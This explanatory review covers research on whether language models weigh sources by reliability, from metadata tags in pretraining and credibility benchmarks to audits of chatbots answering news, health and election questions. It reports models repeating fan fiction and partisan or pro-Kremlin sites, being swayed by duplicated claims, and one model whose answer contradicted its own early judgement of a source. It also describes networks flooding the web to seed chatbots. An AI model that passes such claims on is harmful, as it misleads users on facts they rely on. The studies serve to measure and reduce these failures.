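A web page's address is a kind of label. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo, which puts each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text during the first 90% of pretraining. The model can use the domain name to predict the text, but it isn't trained to predict the domain name itself. In the last 10%, the model trains on pages without domain names so that it also works without them.

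The researchers compared models with 1.6 billion parameters on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, including TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Training | Average of ten tests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 | 35.2 |
| Standard, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 | 37.8 |
| MeCo, 160 billion tokens | 56.7 | 38.5 |

MeCo reached the same average score as standard training with a third less data. Standard training on 80 billion more tokens raised the TruthfulQA score nearly as much as MeCo did, so MeCo's gain may not show that the model had learned which sites to believe. Each result also comes from a single training run, and with about 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is around 1.5 points per score.

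Addresses also affected the finished model's answers. It scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when the address of a trivia site preceded each question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned what sort of text goes with each address, but this need not involve judging reliability, since trivia sites contain many questions followed by correct answers.

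When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average was still 56.7. With labels that gave each page's topic instead of its source, it was 56.6. The benefit seems to come from marking which pages belong together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to prioritise useful sources, or may have learned to organise the text without any information about quality.

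In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) attached the address, country and continent to news articles used in training. To test whether a model would change its answer to suit the country, they used 1,700 pairs in which the same question has different right answers in two countries. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia. Every model received the country with the question, so the comparison isolates the effect of the labels in training. Training with the labels raised the share of pairs in which the model's preference switched correctly from 6.0% to 7.8% at one billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% at three billion.

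Neither study tested whether a model can tell true claims from false ones. In MAPLE, both answers are true, each in its own country. MeCo's tests never compared a reliable page with an unreliable one.

### When a label affects what a model learns

Labels may work when they help predict something the model is trained to produce, and fail when they don't. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the tag showed whether a definition would help predict answers elsewhere in the training text. TechNews's record helped predict the unsourced descriptions. A web address helps predict the words on the page.

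A warning on the Sheeran documents may help a model predict further warnings, but it doesn't help predict the rest of the text, because all the documents tell the same story and nothing else in the training text depends on whether that story is true. Training therefore doesn't penalize a model for learning the story as if it had no warning. Naming famous institutions as sources in Slocum and colleagues' documents was equally uninformative, because every document supported the same claim regardless of its source. A denial inside the sentence that states the claim works because the model has to produce the denial as part of that sentence.

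This is an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways, including the size of the models and whether the claims contradicted what they had already learned. A small trial by Mayne and colleagues counts against it. They trained a model on flagged documents together with documents that plainly described the same claims as false, which could have taught it what the flags meant, but the results were mixed or negative. The trial may have been too small, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the aliases of about 1,000 people for each tag. If the inference is right, though, such training should eventually work.

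*It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text in which individual claims carry expressions of confidence or doubt. The models learned to write these expressions themselves. In three of the four models, passages with mostly doubtful expressions were less accurate, with factual precision falling from 0.50 to 0.41 in one case and from 0.44 to 0.40 in another. This fits the inference, because the expressions are part of what the models produce, but it does not settle the question. A stronger test would include a model trained on the same expressions placed at random.

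Training can also give a label too much influence over a model. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept statements inside a tag marked "facts". When users challenged a false statement in the tag, the original model kept affirming it in 0.6% of conversations, while the trained models did so in 47% to 55%. An internal measure of falsity fell almost to zero for false statements inside the tag. It fell by about four fifths for false statements outside the tag, so the training had made the models less sensitive to falsehood in general.

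*Epistemic Goggles* (2026) reports that models trained on documents marked as fiction identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. It proposes using a separate module, trained in advance, to edit each training update so that the model learns the content as fiction, with the documents left unchanged. The effect lasted when further training pushed the model back towards the claim, whereas earlier methods had failed. But the module doesn't detect falsehoods, so somebody still has to decide which documents it should treat as fiction.

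To test the inference directly, researchers could train two models on documents that use the same warning. For the first model, other documents would contradict the claims that carried warnings and confirm the rest. For the second, researchers would place the warnings at random. Both models would then train on new stories with warnings. If the inference is right, only the first model should learn to reject the stories.

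Ordinary web text probably lies between these two cases. Models generally treat Harry Potter as fictional, and Mayne and colleagues point out that many pages describe him as a character in books and films. Retracted scientific papers are closer to the team's experiment, because a retraction notice often sits above the original text, with its conclusions unchanged. In rough early trials, the team found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions, although it could identify the paper as retracted when asked about it by name. They did not pursue this, because the training data may also include copies from before the retraction and commentary on the papers.

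Even when a label works, the model learns only how well the source agrees with the rest of its training text. If Krasheninnikov and colleagues had swapped the answers in the first stage, the model would have treated the other tag as the reliable one. A model trained on a corpus that consistently repeats a falsehood could likewise learn to favour the sources that spread it.

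## Reliable and unreliable documents in one prompt

A chatbot that searches the web may receive a government report and a forum joke in the same prompt, each with its web address. The addresses are still in the prompt when the model answers, so the model could use them to decide which document to follow. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) studies whether models do this.

One example concerns an invented agency called the National Institute for Disability Prevention and Rehabilitation Services. An encyclopedia entry with the address britannica.com gives the agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a piece of fan fiction gives it as $9.5 billion. A careful reader would accept the $11 billion figure, because an encyclopedia's editors check such figures and a fiction writer doesn't need to.

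### The SMeL Test

GPT-4o wrote the documents for the Synthetic Media Literacy (SMeL) Test, imitating Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, the forums Reddit and 4chan, a fan fiction website, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no named author. Ahdritz and Kleiman treat the first three as reliable. The documents describe invented agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Each prompt also contains irrelevant web pages and instructs the model to assess the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

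There are three tasks:

1. **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should reply "I don't know".
2. **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures, and the model should give the reliable one's.
3. **Filtering while summarising.** A reliable and an unreliable document each contain different facts, and the model should leave the unreliable one's out of its summary.

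The table shows error rates with fan fiction as the unreliable document and a Britannica entry as the reliable one.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Contradiction | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | 23.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 99.8% | 14.0% | 79.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.3% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
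| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested a smaller Gemma model and two Llama models. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so the error rates may not apply to current chatbots.

When models had only an unreliable source, the lowest error rate was 37.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4chan posts. The instructions may partly explain these errors. Models had to discard "less trustworthy" sources, which is unclear when only one document is relevant. They also had to write nothing but the answer, so a model couldn't add that its figure came from a short story. Still, a user who received only the figure wouldn't know where it came from.

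When the documents contradicted each other, all the models in the table had error rates below the 50% expected from random choice, so they were using some difference between the sources. The order of the documents also affected some models. GPT-4o's accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher when the Britannica entry came after the fan fiction, while Llama 3.3 70B's was about 14 points higher when the entry came first. Order had no clear effect on o3-mini.

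Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable website. They inserted conflicting details into each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. Error rates rose to 28.8% for GPT-4o and 24.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They may have risen because both articles in a pair were written as news, so models could no longer rely on differences in style. The scoring also counts "I don't know" as an error, and Gemini gave that answer 22% of the time, so it stated the unreliable website's version in only about 2% of cases.

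In the summary task, the unreliable document added a fact that the reliable one didn't mention, so there was no contradiction to notice. Llama 3.3 70B graded the summaries, and any grading mistakes it made would affect the error rates.

Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models such as o3 do better on all three tasks, but their results clearly support this only for contradictions. With a single unreliable document, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only reasoning model that did much better than the rest. In the summary task, o3 did worse than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, in 11 of 12 pairings of sources.

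### Government agencies, newspapers and individuals

The documents in the SMeL Test differ in style as well as in their addresses. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) presented all information in plain tables to isolate the effect of the source's name. They built 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, companies and other subjects. The tables in a pair differ in one detail, and both versions are equally plausible. For example, Sarah Kim's date of birth is 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other.

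The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources of four types: government agencies (such as the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. They then measured how much the names changed a model's answer:

$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A, out of the two answers on offer. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date 55% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 75% when the first table comes from the registry and the second from a social media account, the source preference is 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because many models favour a table for its position.

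Researchers tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. All 13 preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven models preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An individual's age, gender or academic title had only weak effects.

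The ranking also held when models could choose "Can't be answered". Nine of the 13 models gave this option an average probability of 20% or less, whether or not the tables had sources, even though the tables provided little basis for choosing either date.

### Stated judgements and actual choices

According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, every model they tested could identify the better sources when asked, including those that went on to repeat the worse source. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, did not choose between two shirt colours, even though its answer described the Reuters article as the more trustworthy source.

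Early in its reasoning on a summary task, Gemini correctly identified a document as fan fiction, to be used "with caution" if other sources supported it. No other source did, but a later draft mentioned that the agency might run grants, which only the fan fiction had suggested, and the final summary named the story's "Climate Resilience Grant Program". Ahdritz and Kleiman describe this as a common error, in which the model identifies an unreliable source at the start but the warning has less effect as the reasoning continues. The model also continues from the text of its own draft, so a false claim in the draft is more likely to appear in the answer.

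Schuster and colleagues compared the models' choices with their stated preferences by asking them, without any tables, questions such as which of two sources they would rate as more credible. They tested 15 contrasts between sources in 13 models, making 195 comparisons. In 139, the stated preference went in the same direction as the model's choices and was stronger. In 38, it went in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people's information in the tables but rated older people as more credible when asked. These reversals tended to occur where a model's choices had differed from those of the other models. Predicting the models' choices from their stated preferences would therefore have given the right direction in most cases, but the wrong one in about one in five.

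A source's past accuracy is better evidence than its type. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gave models the histories of two sources, then swapped the histories. Three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the more reliable source about 99% to 100% of the time, but the swap changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models identified the more reliable source about as well, and the swap changed their choices much more.

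### Repeating a weak source's claim

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether repetition could overcome the preference for government sources. In each case a government agency supported one answer and social media supported the other, in one of three ways:

- **Two accounts, two tables.** Two different accounts each posted the same table.
- **Two accounts, one table.** A single table named both accounts as its source.
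- **One account, two tables.** The same account posted the same table twice.

The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly to the number of sources. Two tables from two accounts shifted the average preference by 34 points, and all 13 models now favoured the social media claim. One table naming both accounts contained the same evidence, but it shifted the average by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. When one account posted the table twice, the second copy added no evidence, yet the shift was 30 points and all 13 models again favoured social media.

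People have a similar tendency, called the illusory truth effect, to find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. Favoring repeated claims makes chatbots vulnerable because some networks flood the web with copies of the same claim. How much weight several copies deserve depends on whether their publishers obtained the information independently, and identical copies usually suggest that they did not.

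Asking models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. They also trained it to stay close to the original model on prompts without repetition. The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media accounts.

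The table shows the results in points. They combine the fine-tuning with a prompt asking the model to consider credibility.

| Comparison | Preference for government, before | After | Effect of repetition, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Government against social media | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |

After the training, repetition had 79.2% less effect in the comparison with no source and 78.3% less in the comparison with social media. One repetition had previously been more than enough to overturn the preference for government. On average it no longer was, though it fell only slightly short in the comparison with social media.

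This result comes from one small model, and the repeated tables were exact copies that software could have deleted. Copies on the web often have different wording, and Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the training would also work on those.

### False claims with respectable labels

If models prefer credible sources, a false claim should mislead them more when it is attributed to a reputable source. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models from the Qwen and OLMo families, using questions that each model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then added misleading passages to the prompt. For example, if the answer to a question was Newton, a passage might credit Leibniz with Newton's other achievements.

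The researchers attributed the passages to sources of low prestige (such as a friend), medium prestige (a blog) or high prestige (an academic paper or a famous news organisation). Accuracy was lower with medium- and high-prestige labels than with low-prestige ones. The drop was larger for facts that the model held in isolation, that is, facts for which it often got related questions wrong.

Asking a model to think step by step didn't reliably help. In the standard version of Qwen3, one misleading passage lowered accuracy on the more isolated facts by 24 points, and by 40 points when the model reasoned first. Asking it to reconsider its answer in a second turn reduced the drop to 15 points.

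*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models adopted a claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible-looking source than when the user merely stated it as an opinion. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive. In most models, the effect was nearly as strong when the user only reported the tool's result, even though the user could easily have made it up.

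It is not always a mistake to follow a source that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a source is right with probability $r$ on questions with four options, and chooses equally among the three wrong options when it errs. If it picks option D, the odds that D is correct should be multiplied by

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \frac{3r}{1-r}$$

If a source is right 90% of the time, the multiplier is 27. A model that had given D a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should now give it odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Choosing D is then reasonable even if D turns out to be wrong. If the source is right 25% of the time, the multiplier is 1, so its choice should make no difference. If the source is never right, the multiplier is 0, and the model should rule D out.

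*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used this rule as a benchmark for two models. Both moved substantially towards the source's choice when the prompt described the source as right 25% of the time, or even 0% of the time. Mentioning an option seems to have made it more attractive regardless of who had chosen it.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) varied the stated reliability of a source that always gave a wrong answer. The table shows its measure of how often models adopted that answer.

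| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma made the most errors when the source was described as 90% reliable, but its answers also changed the most with the stated reliability. Qwen followed the source about equally often whatever reliability the prompt stated. GPT's answers also barely changed, but it rarely adopted the wrong answer, perhaps because it was already confident of the right one. A test that counted only wrong answers at 90% would have ranked Qwen above Gemma, even though Qwen made no use of the stated reliability.

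Models also respond to how a source explains its success. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), an informant always had the same record of correct forecasts but credited them to a measuring post, a spirit, or intuition. Every model, including GPT-5, gave less weight to the informant's other claims about the natural world when the informant credited a spirit rather than the post. Some models discounted those claims about as much when the informant credited intuition, so these models may have been responding to the lack of a method that anyone could check.

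### News brands in screenshots

A model can also see a publisher's name in an image. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave seven models screenshots of news articles and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They changed only the publisher's name at the top of the page. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" (counting only "yes" and "no") ranged from about 99.8% for the New York Times to 1% for the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The logo alone, without the name in readable text, produced a similar ranking.

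The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. With so few outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The model also made errors, such as rating the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, when the website ranks them the other way round.

Liao and Cao then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The sensational version got a "yes" with an average probability of about 83% under a respected outlet's name, while the well-sourced version got about 27% under a tabloid's name. The outlet's name had 1.8 times as much influence as the quality of the sourcing, and more influence in five of the seven models.

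The wording of the question partly explains this result. Liao and Cao asked whether the *source* was credible, and one sensational article is weak evidence about the whole New York Times. Asking whether the article's claims were true might have produced a smaller effect. However, the model could recognise good sourcing. When asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, it based its answer almost entirely on the text rather than the outlet. Telling it to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the outlet's advantage by 89%.

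A named author or a reference to an authority within the article had little effect in these models, much less than the sourcing did. This contrasts with Xu and colleagues' results. They also described the source in words, but their models answered factual questions instead of rating a publisher.

### Credible sources and true claims

The SMeL Test counts an answer as correct if it matches the reliable document. In one example, the documents give different budgets for an agency that doesn't exist, so neither figure is true. If the researchers had swapped the two figures, the correct answer would have become $9.5 billion. A perfect score would therefore show that a model prefers documents that look reliable, but not that it can detect a false claim.

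The addresses in the test are also false. GPT-4o wrote the encyclopedia entry, and the researchers put britannica.com above it. A model that always trusted this label would do very well on the contradiction task and very badly in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the claims under prestigious names were wrong. Unlike the models in the contradiction task, Xu's had learned the right answers in training, so their best policy was to weigh that independent evidence against the label.

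A label is less reliable if dishonest people can use it. Suppose 95% of the claims on an encyclopedia's real pages are true, but 30% of the pages bearing its name are forgeries whose claims are all false. Then only 66.5% (0.7 × 0.95) of the claims under that name are true. Software that fetches a page from the web can record its actual address, which makes forgery harder. Forgery is much easier in a screenshot or in text that a user pastes into the chat.

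Even when the labels are genuine, the ranking of sources that models have learned won't suit every subject. Schuster and colleagues point out that private interests can capture institutions, and that a marginalised individual may know more than an official body. They mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda, whereas a model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have chosen Pravda.

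In *What Counts as Evidence?*, the better models returned to nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt included a trusted check of the disputed fact. Their difficulty was weighing conflicting sources without such a check.

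## Chatbots answering questions on news, health and elections

Since 2024, fact-checkers, journalists and academics have tested popular chatbots on thousands of questions about news, health and elections, and have reported failure rates from about 5% to 90%. The products and dates differ, but much of the variation comes from what the testers asked and what they counted as a failure. Some based their questions on false claims already in circulation, which tests how well a chatbot resists such claims. Others asked what ordinary users ask, so their results are a better guide to everyday use.

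### News

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about current affairs and rated more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, major inaccuracies in 20%, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, in 31%. More than half of the answers with a significant problem therefore contained no major inaccuracy.

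Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims spreading online. Several models gave false information, both before and after the charity wrote about the claims.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers more ordinary questions, such as whether voters need identification. Every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, Full Fact researchers asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions. They scored the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But several models presented rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout the country.

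Other errors concerned facts that had changed. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the benchmark, gives several examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly support payment for asylum seekers as £8.86, a figure out of date since June 2025. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several models gave that year on some days and 2022 on others.

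One error came from correct sources. On 4 August, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, so its figure wrongly included the people who arrived on 1 August.

NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests chatbots on false claims. It has a commercial interest in the results. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

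In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of NewsGuard's tests, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. The rate was 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's chatbot. A year earlier, the average rate was about half as high, but the chatbots also declined to answer 31% of the questions. By 2025 they had gained web search and declined none.

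The doubling is partly a result of the chatbots refusing fewer questions in 2025. If they repeated false claims in 17.5% of tests in 2024 and answered only 69% of the questions, about 25% of their answers that year were false, compared with 35% in 2025. The share of all tests in which they rejected the false claim also rose, from about 52% to 65%, if every answer that didn't repeat the claim rejected it.

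NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot given this question rejected its premise. On average, chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

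NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. This standard was lenient for search engines, since one good link was enough to pass, yet the chatbots failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers provided useful context and links.

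### Health

In an audit published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 health questions each (HealthDay, 2026). Two experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, with 30% rated somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

Tiller and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that attract misinformation, so the rate for everyday health questions could be much lower. They collected the answers in February 2025 from models that the companies have since replaced, and they noted that the chatbots did not look up current information by default. The audit therefore can't show how well a current chatbot with web search answers health questions.

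The differences between subjects may have lasted longer. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Vaccines and cancer have large bodies of research and official guidance, while much of the writing on diet and exercise comes from people with something to sell. *New sources of inaccuracy?* likewise predicts that models will be more reliable on subjects where good text is plentiful and experts agree.

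Most of the newer evidence consists of individual cases, which show that the errors still occur but not how often. For example, *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites a January 2026 Guardian investigation that found misleading Google summaries about cancer, liver tests and mental health.

### Elections

Chatbots' answers about voting have been a concern since the 2024 American primaries. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) describes a workshop where election officials and AI researchers asked five models practical questions, such as where to find the nearest polling place. They rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. When they asked where to vote in ZIP code 19121, a Philadelphia neighbourhood, Gemini replied that no such voting precinct existed.

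In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported a much higher failure rate. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and 90% of their answers about elections failed. An answer could fail for a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, whose author was one of Forum AI's experts. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half of them failed for other reasons alone.

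*AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* found that, on average, 44.4% of chatbot answers to 75 questions about the Scottish election of May 2026 were at least partly wrong. The rate was 46% for ChatGPT and only 9% for Grok.

Error rates were lower in a study that used real questions from voters. Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, tested seven products: Claude, Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT, Perplexity and two Google search features. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the results for October 2026. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error.

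The error rate depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date on about a third of the voting questions, Copilot on a quarter and ChatGPT on a tenth. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Yet Claude repeated false news least often in NewsGuard's audit of August 2025. Its models had changed between the two tests, but resisting a rumour and finding the current deadline are also different abilities, and a product can be good at one without being good at the other.

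Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had collected some answers through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results.

IFPG also found that the chatbots generally cited less trustworthy websites when asked about attacks candidates had made on their opponents than when asked other questions. When asked who was winning a race, they often cited betting markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi instead of polls.

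Two further tests looked at partisan websites that pose as independent local news, often called "pink slime". NewsGuard analysts described the first in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length. The analysts chose 12 such sites, six on each side of politics, and asked seven chatbots 24 questions each about candidates and issues that the sites had covered. The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers, with rates from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that a source was partisan.

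The analysts chose topics that the sites had covered, so a typical election question would lead to such a site less often. Citing a partisan site is not an error in itself, since the article may be accurate, but a reader who thinks the article comes from an independent newspaper will give it too much weight.

NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) examined a network of 37 websites, all set up on the same day in September 2026. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, a Democrat running for Congress. When NPR's reporters asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first and cited the Beacon.

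The reporters asked 37 questions about ten House races, each question once. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini never cited it, but declined to answer seven questions. The network's articles misled mainly through what they left out and through the name at the top of the page. They often linked to genuine sources such as voting records, so a check of individual claims might find little wrong.

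### The Pravda network

An older dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow. Newport and Jankowicz (2025), in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, warned that such networks publish in bulk so that chatbots will absorb their claims. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread, and about a third of the answers repeated them. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *As Russia and China 'Seed Chatbots With Lies'*, called this "a fundamental weakness of the AI industry".

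In August 2025, Alyukov and colleagues published a reply, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They had run their own test of four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% cited Kremlin-linked websites, in most cases with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of data voids, subjects with few reliable pages for a search to find, rather than because the network had manipulated the models.

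Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things. NewsGuard started from the network's own false claims. A newly invented story almost always falls into a data void, because reliable outlets have no reason to cover something that never happened, at least until a fact-checker takes up the story. In August 2025, for example, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether the Moldovan politician Igor Grosu had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, and six wrongly said he had. The one-third figure therefore estimates how often chatbots repeated a Pravda claim when asked about it, and is weak evidence of how often users came across one.

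NewsGuard's tests also can't show that propaganda has corrupted the models themselves. A model's training data usually ends months before its release, so a chatbot that repeats a recent story has probably found it through web search. To test for corruption in training, researchers would have to ask about older claims with search turned off, and compare models trained before and after the network began publishing.

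Results from the American elections partly support the data-void explanation. ChatGPT cited the network of fake local news sites in about half of its answers about House races, which many outlets cover. NPR also asked about five Michigan city council candidates, who get far less coverage, and ChatGPT cited the network for all five.

But a lack of good pages can't fully explain these errors. Google's products had access to the same web when they answered questions about the same House races, and they never cited the network. The chatbots Full Fact tested continued to repeat some false claims after a fact check had appeared. The number of pages repeating a false claim could also matter even where good pages exist, since models tend to favour a claim that appears several times in one prompt.

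The two explanations suggest different remedies. If data voids are the cause, reliable publishers can help by writing about false stories early. If search tools are accepting propaganda sites as sources, the companies have to exclude those sites, which is difficult. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda websites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

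### Sources retrieved for ordinary questions

To find out what people ask chatbots, Ceron and colleagues labelled 3,077 requests for information from four collections of real conversations from 2023 to 2025. They then trained a program on these labels and applied it to more than 1.8 million requests. About 37% of the requests for information concerned sensitive subjects such as health, money or law, and only about 2% concerned politics.

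They put such questions to three models, with and without web search. For each model, they measured source quality as the share of retrieved informational websites with a high credibility rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. They measured accuracy with a program that splits an answer into separate claims, searches Google for evidence on each one and produces a score between 0 and 1.

| Model | Accuracy score without search | Accuracy score with search | Highly credible sources, factual questions | Highly credible sources, questions needing judgement |
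|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | 63.2% | 70.1% |

Most of the rated sources were highly credible, and the rest weren't necessarily bad, because the measure counts only sources with a high rating. GPT-5.4 used far fewer websites than the other two models. For the factual questions, it used 802, compared with 4,950 for Gemini and 5,844 for Claude. It may have kept its share of highly credible sources high by relying on a short list of well-known publishers, which would also make its sources less varied.

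Better sources did not make the answers much more accurate. Only Gemini's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount with search, and Gemini had the lowest share of highly credible sources. This may be because the questions came from old conversations, and the models had probably learned many of the answers in training. Search should help more with questions about recent news.

If an accuracy score of about 0.9 means that roughly nine out of ten claims are right, and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has only a 35% chance of containing no error. The checking program could also miss errors because it searches the web as the models do. If false pages dominate the results for some question, the answer and the check could both go wrong in the same way.

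### From the web page to the answer

Google claimed that microscopic bees power computers, repeating an April Fool's article. This error arose in much the same way as the more serious ones.

1. **A good page has to exist.** Few people would write a serious article to explain that bees do not power computers, so the joke probably had little competition.
2. **The search has to find it.** Search software looks for pages that match the question, and an article about bees in computers matches a question about bees in computers very well.
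3. **The model has to rely on the right page.** The absurdity of the claim and the date of publication could both have identified the article as satire, but the model treated it as a factual source.
4. **The answer has to report the page properly.** Google's summary could have said that the story came from an April Fool's article. It presented the story as fact.

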